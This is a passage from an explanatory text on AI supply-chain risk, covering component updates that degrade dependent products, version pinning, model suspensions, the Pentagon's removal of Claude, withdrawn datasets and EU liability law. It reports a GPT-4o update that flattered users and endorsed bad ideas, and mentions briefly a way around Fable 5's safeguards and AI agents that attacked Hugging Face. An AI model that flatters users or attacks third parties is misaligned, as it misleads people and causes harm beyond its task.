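In a correction cascade, improving the bottom model can harm the layers built on it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining those layers after each update doesn't always solve this. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if the new component does better on its own test but something that depends on it gets worse, even after retraining.

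They tried this on software of the kind that a self-driving car might use. One model compares pictures from two cameras to work out how far away things are, and other models use the results to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with one that had a lower error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. These are the detectors' scores out of 100:

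| Detector | Old distance model | Better distance model | Perfect distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, second design | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores fell. On a second measure, which judges positions as seen from above, all four fell. The last column shows that accurate distances help, but the new model was more accurate only within 20 metres. It was less accurate beyond that, and most cars were far away.

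The result for pedestrians is more surprising, because the researchers scored those detectors only on people within 20 metres. But they had trained the detectors on people at every distance, and the noisier data about distant people probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers left distant people out of the training data, both designs did better with the new distance model than with the old one.

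Wu and colleagues divide a product's avoidable error into three parts. Call the product's actual error L and the lowest error that any design could achieve L*. Let A be the lowest error possible with this particular component, and B the lowest possible with this component and the type of model that the integrator has built on it. Then

L − L* = (A − L*) + (B − A) + (L − B)

The first part, A − L*, comes from information that the component doesn't provide. B − A comes from a type of model that can't make full use of the component's output, and L − B comes from too little training data or imperfect training. An update can increase any of them. An integrator can choose another type of model or collect more data, but it can't recover information that the new component leaves out, as probably happened with the distant cars.

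Improving one component can also make a product that combines two components worse. Suppose the clinic flags a message if either of two sorters flags it. Out of 100 urgent messages, the first sorter catches 80 and the second catches 85. The first catches 12 of the 15 that the second misses, so together they catch 97. Then the first sorter's supplier releases a better version that catches exactly the same 85 messages as the second. The first sorter now catches five more messages than before, but the two together catch only 85, which is 12 fewer.

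The driving experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but not how often they do, because it used one set of images and the researchers deliberately compared distance models with different training goals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that improving a component often also improves the products that use it.

### Counting newly broken cases

An integrator can look for this problem by running both versions on the same cases. A newly broken case is one that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the software firm tries an update to its sorter on 1,000 labelled messages:

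| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The old version got 900 right and the new one gets 920, because the update fixes 50 messages and breaks 30. The firm would probably announce that accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%. But its test messages came from two customers:

| | Bank | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the test | 600 | 400 |
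| Fixed | 46 | 4 |
| Newly broken | 4 | 26 |
| Change in the number right | +42 | −22 |

Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 400 messages are urgent and that the old version flagged 90 of them. The new version gets 26 messages wrong that the old one got right, and 24 of these are urgent messages that it no longer flags. It flags only one urgent message that the old version missed, so it catches 67 of the 100. At 20 urgent messages a week, the clinic would go from missing two to missing six or seven.

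The bank should accept the update, because its clerks will find the few complaints it newly misses by the next working day, but the clinic should refuse it. Nobody could have reached these decisions from the overall accuracy alone.

Some differences between versions are due to chance. If two versions are equally good, each case on which they differ is as likely to be fixed as broken. A split at least as uneven as 50 fixed to 30 broken would then happen about 3% of the time, so the update is probably better overall. A split as uneven as the clinic's 24 to 1 would happen less than once in half a million tries. Language models can also give different answers to the same message. The firm should therefore run the old version twice and count the cases it gets right the first time and wrong the second. If there are eight, about eight of the 30 newly broken cases may be due to chance.

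Counting newly broken cases also matters because staff learn which mistakes a system tends to make. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who worked with an AI system did worse after the system improved. For example, the clinic's nurses may have learned that the sorter misses apologetic messages, so they look for those first. If a new version handles apologetic messages well but misses messages about children, the nurses will still be looking for the wrong messages first.

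The clinic should choose its limit before it sees any results. It might reject any update that breaks more than two of its 100 saved urgent messages. An update that breaks none of them could still break up to 3% of future urgent messages, by the rule of three.

### Pinned versions, staged releases and notice periods

The clinic can refuse the update only if the firm lets it keep the old version. A pinned version is one that doesn't change until the user chooses to update it. Someone who downloads a model's weights has a pinned version automatically, but a customer of an online service depends on the supplier to keep the old version running.

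The main drawback of pinning is that a pinned component keeps its faults. Many organisations were still using Epic's old sepsis model three years after a better one came out. The benefits office may also keep using an outdated version of its downloaded sorter, because it won't hear about corrections. Pinning is also expensive for a supplier, which has to run and secure every old version that a customer still wants. Most suppliers will eventually retire old versions, so pinning usually only postpones an update.

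Pinning a model by name may also fix less than the customer thinks. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, doesn't answer certain queries about cybersecurity and biology. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic routes those queries to Opus 4.8, another of its models. A customer who has pinned Fable 5 may therefore be using two models. Filters and the supplier's hidden instructions can change too, so an integrator should ask what the supplier promises to keep fixed.

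In a staged release, the supplier sends a small share of requests to the new version, watches for problems and then increases the share. This limits the damage from an obvious fault but doesn't protect small customers well. If the firm sends 5% of requests to its new sorter for a week, the sorter will receive only about one of the clinic's 20 urgent messages, too few to reveal that it has become much worse for patients. The first customers also bear a risk that they may not have agreed to. The firm could instead start with customers who can repair the harm from a mistake, for example by updating the bank some weeks before the clinic.

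Notice periods give customers time to do their own tests. The clinic could run its saved messages through a new version in a day. A silent trial with 100 new urgent messages would take five weeks, so two months' notice would leave time to discuss the results. But every customer would keep the old version's faults for those two months. That is too long to leave a serious security hole open, so a supplier needs to be able to make urgent fixes sooner. The clinic should run its saved messages through the model after an urgent fix too, because changing one part of a learned model can change the rest.

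Pinning a version until an agreed end date is probably the best default for a small organisation. The component then doesn't change unexpectedly, and someone has to look at the newer version by the end date.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

Even a large, careful supplier can miss a serious fault in its own tests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and restoring the earlier version took about a day.

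In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

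The trial couldn't easily have caught this fault, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. An organisation that used ChatGPT for advice on benefits claims would have needed its own test, such as entering a claimant's mistaken belief about a deadline and checking whether the answer confirmed it. Developers who called a dated version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept that version during the episode, but people using ChatGPT could not choose to keep an earlier version.

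### Why outside updates undermine a safety case

Regulators in industries such as aviation and nuclear power often ask for a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that traditional safety cases assume the system stays as it was when the regulator approved it. Makers of aircraft software, for instance, freeze it after certification. But an AI product often depends on another company's model, which can change without notice, and the product's owner can't predict or check how the risks will change with it.

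Suppose the clinic's safety case claims that the sorter flags at least 85% of urgent messages and cites a silent trial as evidence. If the firm replaces the sorter that night, the claim may still be true, but the clinic no longer has any evidence for it and might not know that it needs to check.

Lee and colleagues recommend recording which evidence belongs to which version, and renewing the claims and evidence as the system changes. This is sensible, but it is a lot of work if every update needs a new five-week trial. The clinic can reduce the work by relying on claims that don't depend on the model. For example, "A nurse reads every message before the clinic closes" stays true however the firm changes its sorter, as long as the nurses keep doing it.

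The clinic can also test for unannounced changes by sending the sorter the same 100 saved messages every morning, marked so that no nurse mistakes them for real ones, and comparing the flags with the previous day's. If an update changes the result for 3% of messages like these, there is about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) that at least one of the 100 flags will change. Comparing the scores behind the flags, if the firm provides them, would reveal smaller changes.

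### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also take a component away for reasons unrelated to most of its users. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer that evening because it could not identify foreign users at scale in real time, as TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* explains.

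The government was concerned about one use of the models, finding weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 is very good at this, and Fable 5 is a similar model with safeguards that limit this ability for the general public. Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Regardless of who was right about the danger, people who used Fable 5 for unrelated tasks, such as translating letters, also lost access to it.

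Opinions about the order differed. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It thought that applying the order's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of leading models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a former Trump administration adviser who called the order "cartoonish" and a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own models as so dangerous.

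On 26 June, the government allowed a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure to resume using Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to deal with security risks and work with officials on standards for future models. Customers could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, after almost three weeks without it.

How much harm this did is less clear. NDTV described thousands of businesses whose work suddenly stopped, and quoted the founder of an Indian security company who called the suspension "an operational shock". But NDTV identified no organisation that had to stop work and gave no measured loss. According to TechTarget, the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few organisations can build a model into important work that quickly. Anthropic's other models also kept running,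 so most customers could return to the one they had used the week before. Software that switches to the newest model automatically may have been an exception. On this evidence, the disruption was probably small, though it would have been much larger if Fable 5 had been available for a year.

Hamilton Mann, who heads a research institute, told TechTarget that the order's timing was unusual because it took away something customers already had. Most export controls specify in advance what companies may not sell and to whom, so customers can plan around them.

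The restored model also differed slightly from the original. RANE (2026) reported that Fable 5 would now route some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Although the name hadn't changed, an integrator that had tested Fable 5 on such tasks in early June needed to test it again in July and count the cases that had passed before but now failed.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

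The American military had used Anthropic's Claude models for much longer, and replacing them was much harder. The dispute that led to their removal was over how the military could use them. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes".

Fortune (2026) reported both sides' statements in March. The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not insert itself into the chain of command by restricting the lawful use of something soldiers depend on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the exceptions were narrow and concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The Pentagon also argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.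 If so, the contract terms would have added few restrictions, but the Pentagon would still have had to accept a supplier's right to set them.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so (Fortune, 2026). A Pentagon memo of 6 March then gave commanders 180 days, which would have ended on 2 September. The memo also applied to contractors' work for the department. CBS News reports that only one official could grant exemptions, and only for essential activities with no workable alternative.

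The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after either deadline, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in military operations against Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the six months began, so the military was replacing Claude while using it in a war.

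Much of the difficulty came from the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to find and sort satellite images, drone footage and other data. The system passed this data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. The Pentagon therefore used Claude partly through Palantir's product and needed Palantir's help to remove it.

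Two people quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) said Maven contained many instructions and automated tasks built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. The head of a security company estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took a little over seven months, so either the estimate was too high for most of these systems or the Pentagon shortened the process. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

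Military Times reports that some of those people delayed on purpose and that one agency's information chief expected the two sides to settle before the deadline. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers complained that they would lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data.

It is uncertain how much of the final delay Maven explains. The BBC said the reason for the delay was unclear. An analyst at Georgetown University told the BBC that Claude would have been hard to remove quickly because it was so deeply built into Maven. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, gave a different account. On 10 September he told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all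 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he was right, something other than Maven caused the last weeks of delay. But his account is hard to reconcile with what the BBC's sources said. They described Maven as one of the main ways the military used Claude throughout the dispute.

Accounts of how well the replacements perform also conflict. In March, a contractor told reporters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Neither offered test results, and both had an interest in the matter. Michael also told Vincent that, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, relying on one model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

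The courts have so far disagreed. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to the government's broader restrictions. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to the majority opinion, quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing some national-security work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

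The majority worried about what a supplier might do to a model that the customer has already approved, which is a version of the problem with safety cases. A customer could partly address this by pinning a version and testing it, without removing the supplier, but that wouldn't have settled the argument over surveillance and weapons.

### Datasets that stay in use after withdrawal

Anthropic could switch off two models in an evening because they ran on computers it controlled, but the publisher of a dataset can only take down its own copy. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of pictures of people. Two of the collections had been removed from their official websites in 2019, when Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, and Duke University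 withdrew DukeMTMC, which contained video of people walking around its campus. Critics had objected that the people in them hadn't consented and that the data helped to develop surveillance.

Peng and colleagues found that researchers went on using both withdrawn datasets. Copies were still online, as were models trained on the data, and other researchers had already made new datasets from it, often under different names. Someone who downloaded one of these later datasets or models might never have heard of the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues concluded that publishers need to look after a dataset for as long as people use it, and that those who build on it or publish research with it share the responsibility.

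LAION-5B was a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, took it down within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. This did not change existing copies of the old version or models that developers had already trained on it.

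An integrator that learns a dataset has been withdrawn should search its component list for the dataset, for other datasets made from it and for models trained on any of them. Many lists won't include this information, because AI bills of materials often leave out the training data. If the integrator finds a match, the right response depends on why the dataset was withdrawn. If the labels were wrong, the integrator should run new tests and perhaps retrain the model. If the content was illegal, it must stop using the data and get legal advice about its copies, and it may also have to replace the model.

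### A withdrawal plan for the clinic

The clinic should write its plan while the sorter still works. The plan should begin with who can switch the sorter off, how to do it and whom to tell. It should then explain what the nurses will do in the first hour, since no substitute will be ready by then.

In the manual fallback, nurses read every message without the sorter's flags. The clinic gets about 400 messages each working day. Suppose all of them are waiting when the clinic opens, and one nurse reads a message a minute. With the sorter, the nurse reads the 23 flagged messages first, so a flagged urgent message waits less than half an hour. Without it, an urgent message waits an average of three hours and 20 minutes, and some wait nearly seven hours. A second nurse would halve these times. The clinic could also ask patients to tick a box if they need help that day, and read those messages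 first. Patients will sometimes misjudge this, so the nurses would still have to read the rest before closing.

Next, the clinic needs a substitute that it has already tested. The Pentagon's experience suggests that the model may be the easiest part to replace, and that most of the work is in what people have built around it. The clinic should keep its own copies of everything it would need to set up another sorter, including its definition of "urgent", the labelled test messages, the thresholds it has tried and any instructions it has written. With these, it could run a first test of another product in a day. Software executives interviewed by TechTarget and NDTV recommend designing products so that models are easy to swap. Some of them sell related services, but the advice is reasonable. This design makes it easier to connect a different model, but that model may behave differently, so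 the clinic would still have to test each substitute and choose a new threshold for it.

A plan that nobody has tried may not work. Twice a year, the clinic could switch off the sorter for a day, with an extra nurse on duty, and measure how long urgent messages wait. It should add a few invented messages whose arrival times it knows. During the first rehearsal, the clinic may find that the only person who knows how to turn off the sorter is on holiday, or that newer nurses have never worked without flags. On another day, the clinic can run the substitute in place of the sorter and check that the substitute's flags reach the nurses.

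The substitute also has to survive whatever took away the original, and this depends on the reason:

| What the clinic loses | Similar case | What the substitute needs |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Fable 5 in June 2026 | A different model, possibly from the same company |
| Everything from one company | Claude at the Pentagon | A different company, with nothing from the first one inside its product |
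| A base model and all its descendants | A serious fault in G | A different base model |
| Every model trained on a certain dataset | LAION-5B | Different training data |

Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for Fable 5 in June, but it would not have helped the Pentagon, which had to remove both. The clinic's position is worse than it looks because all three of its AI products probably depend on G. If a court or regulator banned G, the clinic could lose its inbox sorter, note writer and website chatbot on the same day. It would also lose any replacement sorter built on G, even one from a fourth company.

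The clinic should ask which base model a substitute uses, and get the answer in writing, before it signs a contract. If the supplier refuses to say, the clinic can run an ancestry test on any product that will answer exam questions. A different base model doesn't guarantee different mistakes, so the clinic still needs to compare the two sorters on its saved urgent messages. It should ask about the base model again each time the supplier announces a new version, because the supplier can change the model without changing the product's name.

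## Dividing responsibility between suppliers and users of a component

The clinic's withdrawal plan depends on information that only its suppliers have, such as which base model a product uses. The suppliers lack information too. The software firm knows how it trained the sorter and could find out why the sorter misses apologetic messages, but it has never seen the clinic's backlog. The clinic knows how long messages wait, but has to ask to learn what the bank's staff meant by "urgent". As a result, the organisation that notices a hazard often cannot fix it, and each can reasonably believe that the other is dealing with it.

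Licences, contracts and laws assign some of this work. Anyone deciding whether to reuse a component needs to know which tasks they assign to whom and which they leave unassigned.

### How developers see their own responsibility

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI, which ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many didn't think this was their job or within their power, since they made one module and somebody else decided what to build with it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes from these interviews that people take responsibility for the parts they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

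Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude is. It is partly reasonable, since an engineer who works on G can't analyse the hazards of every clinic that might use it. But if everyone in the chain thinks this way, nobody analyses the hazards of any clinic.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) examine the legal side of the problem. They call it an "algorithmic supply chain" when several organisations contribute to how an AI system is made, deployed and used. Each organisation has an "accountability horizon", beyond which it can't see who else is involved. For example, the software firm can see the clinic but not the benefits office. *Position is Power* (2025) finds the same difficulty with system prompts, the standing instructions that organisations add to a language model before a user types anything. Several organisations can add instructions, but each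 sees only its own, so perhaps none of them knows the full text that shapes the answers.

More disclosure would solve only part of this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the chain. The first, and the only one that disclosure helps with, is that a supplier may keep the risk confidential. The second is that the supplier may not know about it either. The third is that the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, as in Neumann and Singh's stakeholder cascade, and appear only once the system is in use.

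The same paper proposes keeping the user primarily responsible while dividing responsibility according to what each organisation contributes to a risk, what it knows, and what it can control or prevent. This seems fair, but a supplier could reduce its responsibility by not looking for risks. The rule should therefore also count what the supplier could easily have found out.

People harmed by a system have the more immediate problem of finding someone who can put things right. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which records are poor and each organisation can plausibly blame another.

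### Usage policies and licences

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with an AI service. A licence sets the conditions for using, copying or changing a model. The supplier usually writes both, and they bind whoever accepts them. They rarely require much of the supplier, and licences for free models usually disclaim any warranty that the model works.

Some licences restrict what a model can be used for. The BigScience research project released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids using it to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Anyone who passes on a modified version has to impose the same restrictions. If G had this licence, the firm would have had to copy the restrictions into the sorter's licence, and the clinic would at least have had a warning. But the clinic could argue that sorting messages isn't medical advice. Other common licences,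 such as Apache 2.0, don't restrict what a model can be used for.

Later models often have looser licences than the models they were built from, so the contractor at the benefits office might never see a restriction that G's maker imposed. A supplier that runs a service can close the account of a customer it catches breaking its policy, but one that has published weights would have to find the user and go to court. Some customers are also powerful enough to reject the restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

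A user can learn from a licence only which uses to avoid, so the clinic could obey it and still not know how soon a nurse must read the unflagged messages.

### Contract terms

A contract can impose duties on both sides. The clinic could ask the software firm for terms like these:

| Subject | What the firm would do | What the clinic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce changes to the model, its threshold or its base model two months ahead, except for urgent fixes | Tell the firm before it uses the sorter for a new purpose |
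| Testing | Let the clinic try each new version before release | Run its saved messages and report newly broken cases |
| Incidents | Warn every customer about a serious fault within two working days | Report missed urgent messages, without patients' names |

The notice term would have prevented the problem that arose when the firm raised the threshold for the bank's sake without telling the clinic. The incident term matters most for a shared component because it ensures that warnings from one customer reach the others.

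Small organisations don't have to draft such terms from scratch. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points to model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, drafted with the European Commission's support, and to sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law. The benefits office could use the public-sector clauses in its agreement with its contractor. However, a template doesn't give the clinic any bargaining power. A large AI company will probably offer only its standard terms, and the clinic would then have to accept them or look elsewhere.

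A contract also binds only the organisations that sign it. The bank's requests can change how the clinic's sorter behaves, but the bank has no contractual duty to the clinic. The firm could require each customer to impose the same terms on anyone it passes the component to, but someone who downloads the weights without signing anything would not be bound by those terms or have to pass them on.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose model suppliers

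Laws can impose duties on organisations that have no contract with each other. The most detailed one so far is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use the systems. A provider is, roughly, anyone who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name.

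Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give integrators documentation that explains what the model can and can't do and helps them meet their own legal duties. It must also publish a summary of the training content. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) stresses that integrators don't have to document the original training data. Their main duty regarding the original model is to rely on the supplier's documentation and pass it on. This is realistic because they have never seen the data, but it means they also pass on any errors in the documentation.

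These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The act exempts many models with free and open-source licences from the duty to supply documentation. The exemption does not cover models classed as posing a systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. If G is an ordinary open model, its maker may not have to send integrators anything. The sorter is probably too narrow to count as a general-purpose model, so the software firm would have no duties under these rules. A model's provider also does not have to find out where people use it.

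### When an integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The strictest parts of the act concern high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control data quality, make human oversight possible and have each system assessed before anyone uses it. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that covers areas such as employment and education. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs independent approval, such as many medical devices, or because it protects the safety of such a product.

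A system can become high-risk without any change to its code, because its classification depends on its purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients but not sorting a bank's complaints. The clinic's inbox sorter might count as triage, and it might also be a medical device. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. So does one that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one, although in the last case a contract can assign the duties differently. If the software firm advertises its sorter to clinics for triage, the firm is the provider, because a supplier's sales material helps to define the system's purpose.

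The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but must help the new provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Under the amendment, a company that doesn't cooperate can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

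That is close to what the clinic needs, but the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The software firm could therefore end the clinic's right to help with one sentence in its terms. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, points out that the act doesn't settle what form this sentence must take or whether the provider must also enforce it by technical means.

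Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a component for it. The agreement must set out the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. July's amendment added AI models to the components covered. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Taken literally, the rule would require the clinic to have a written agreement with G's maker, which may not know the clinic exists. The paragraph has no opt-out, so CERRE considers it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses must still cooperate as a component supplier.

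CERRE also finds that the act does not directly require an organisation that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The act does not clearly require providers to watch for new uses either, and doing so could be impossible for a company with thousands of customers. The undeclared use that Sculley and colleagues warned about in 2015 can therefore still be legal. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to CERRE's series, and its requests for light rules suit companies like these, but anyone can check the gaps it describes against the text of the act.

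CERRE gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different companies. One system estimates the risk of an operation. Its score helps set the anaesthetic advice and the ward's alarm threshold, and the ward's alarms help determine who gets a bed. The first system's supplier releases an update that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The supplier had planned for such updates in its original assessment, so this one probably isn't a substantial modification that needs a new assessment. But the ward's alarm system now receives scores outside the range used to test it, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. This is the same problem as the self-defeating improvements that Wu and colleagues measured, and the act doesn't make clear who has to look for it.

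A provider can also influence which later changes count as substantial. If its first assessment describes the system and its future updates broadly, fewer of those updates need a new assessment. For some uses, the provider can conclude that the system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The benefits office's contractor might argue that sorting letters is preparatory work. The authorities can overrule such a conclusion, but only if they look into the case.

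None of Article 25 applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. When the rules will apply to the clinic therefore depends on how the law classifies its sorter. For products, the Commission may limit some of the duties, including those in Article 25, where product laws protect people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

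A high-risk system already in use on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the amendment's introduction, the exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. A supplier that sells one copy in November 2027 could therefore sell identical copies to new customers for years. Because the exemption depends on changes in design, a high-risk system could be sold to very different hospitals and stay exempt.

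### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, this happens only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the person doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

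Suppose G has 8 billion weights and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing power as

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For G this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. A contractor who tunes the model in three passes over 3,000 messages of 200 tokens each uses about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, nearly three million times less than the threshold. Almost no ordinary integrator will cross it.

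Someone who crosses that threshold usually has to document only the change and the data used for it. If the model has systemic risk, however, all the systemic-risk duties apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The test is easy to apply, and treating every small office that tunes a model like a leading AI company would make little sense. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. For example, planting a backdoor or fine-tuning on insecure code could change it greatly while staying far below the threshold. The high-risk rules can still cover the finished system, because Article 25 has no computing threshold for a change of purpose.

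### Liability for defective components

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It counts software as a product, including AI software that runs as an online service. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter use after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

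*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive extends this strict liability to makers of defective software and components. Under Article 8, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective, the product's manufacturer agreed to include it, and it made the whole product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into use also counts as a manufacturer.

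An injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies can then dispute their shares among themselves. This is a good answer to the "nobody's fault" problem, because the injured person doesn't have to work out which part of the supply chain failed before getting any money. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if a company refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A provider that ignores its duties under the AI Act could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

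Suppliers of reused components still have several defences. A component's maker isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from that product manufacturer's instructions. The software firm would say that its sorter worked well for bank complaints and that the clinic's system was badly designed. Its case would be weaker if it had sold the same sorter to clinics, because a product must also be safe for uses its maker could reasonably foresee. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify for this exemption, and courts will probably have to decide.

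The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a claimant who loses a month's benefits because of a sorter's mistake can't sue under it, and neither can a bank customer who loses money. They would have to rely on contracts or other national law.

Outside the EU, courts often have to apply older laws. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes California's lawsuit against OpenAI, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as a test of whether courts can use laws written for people to hold a company responsible for what its models did.

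### Supervising the suppliers that banks depend on

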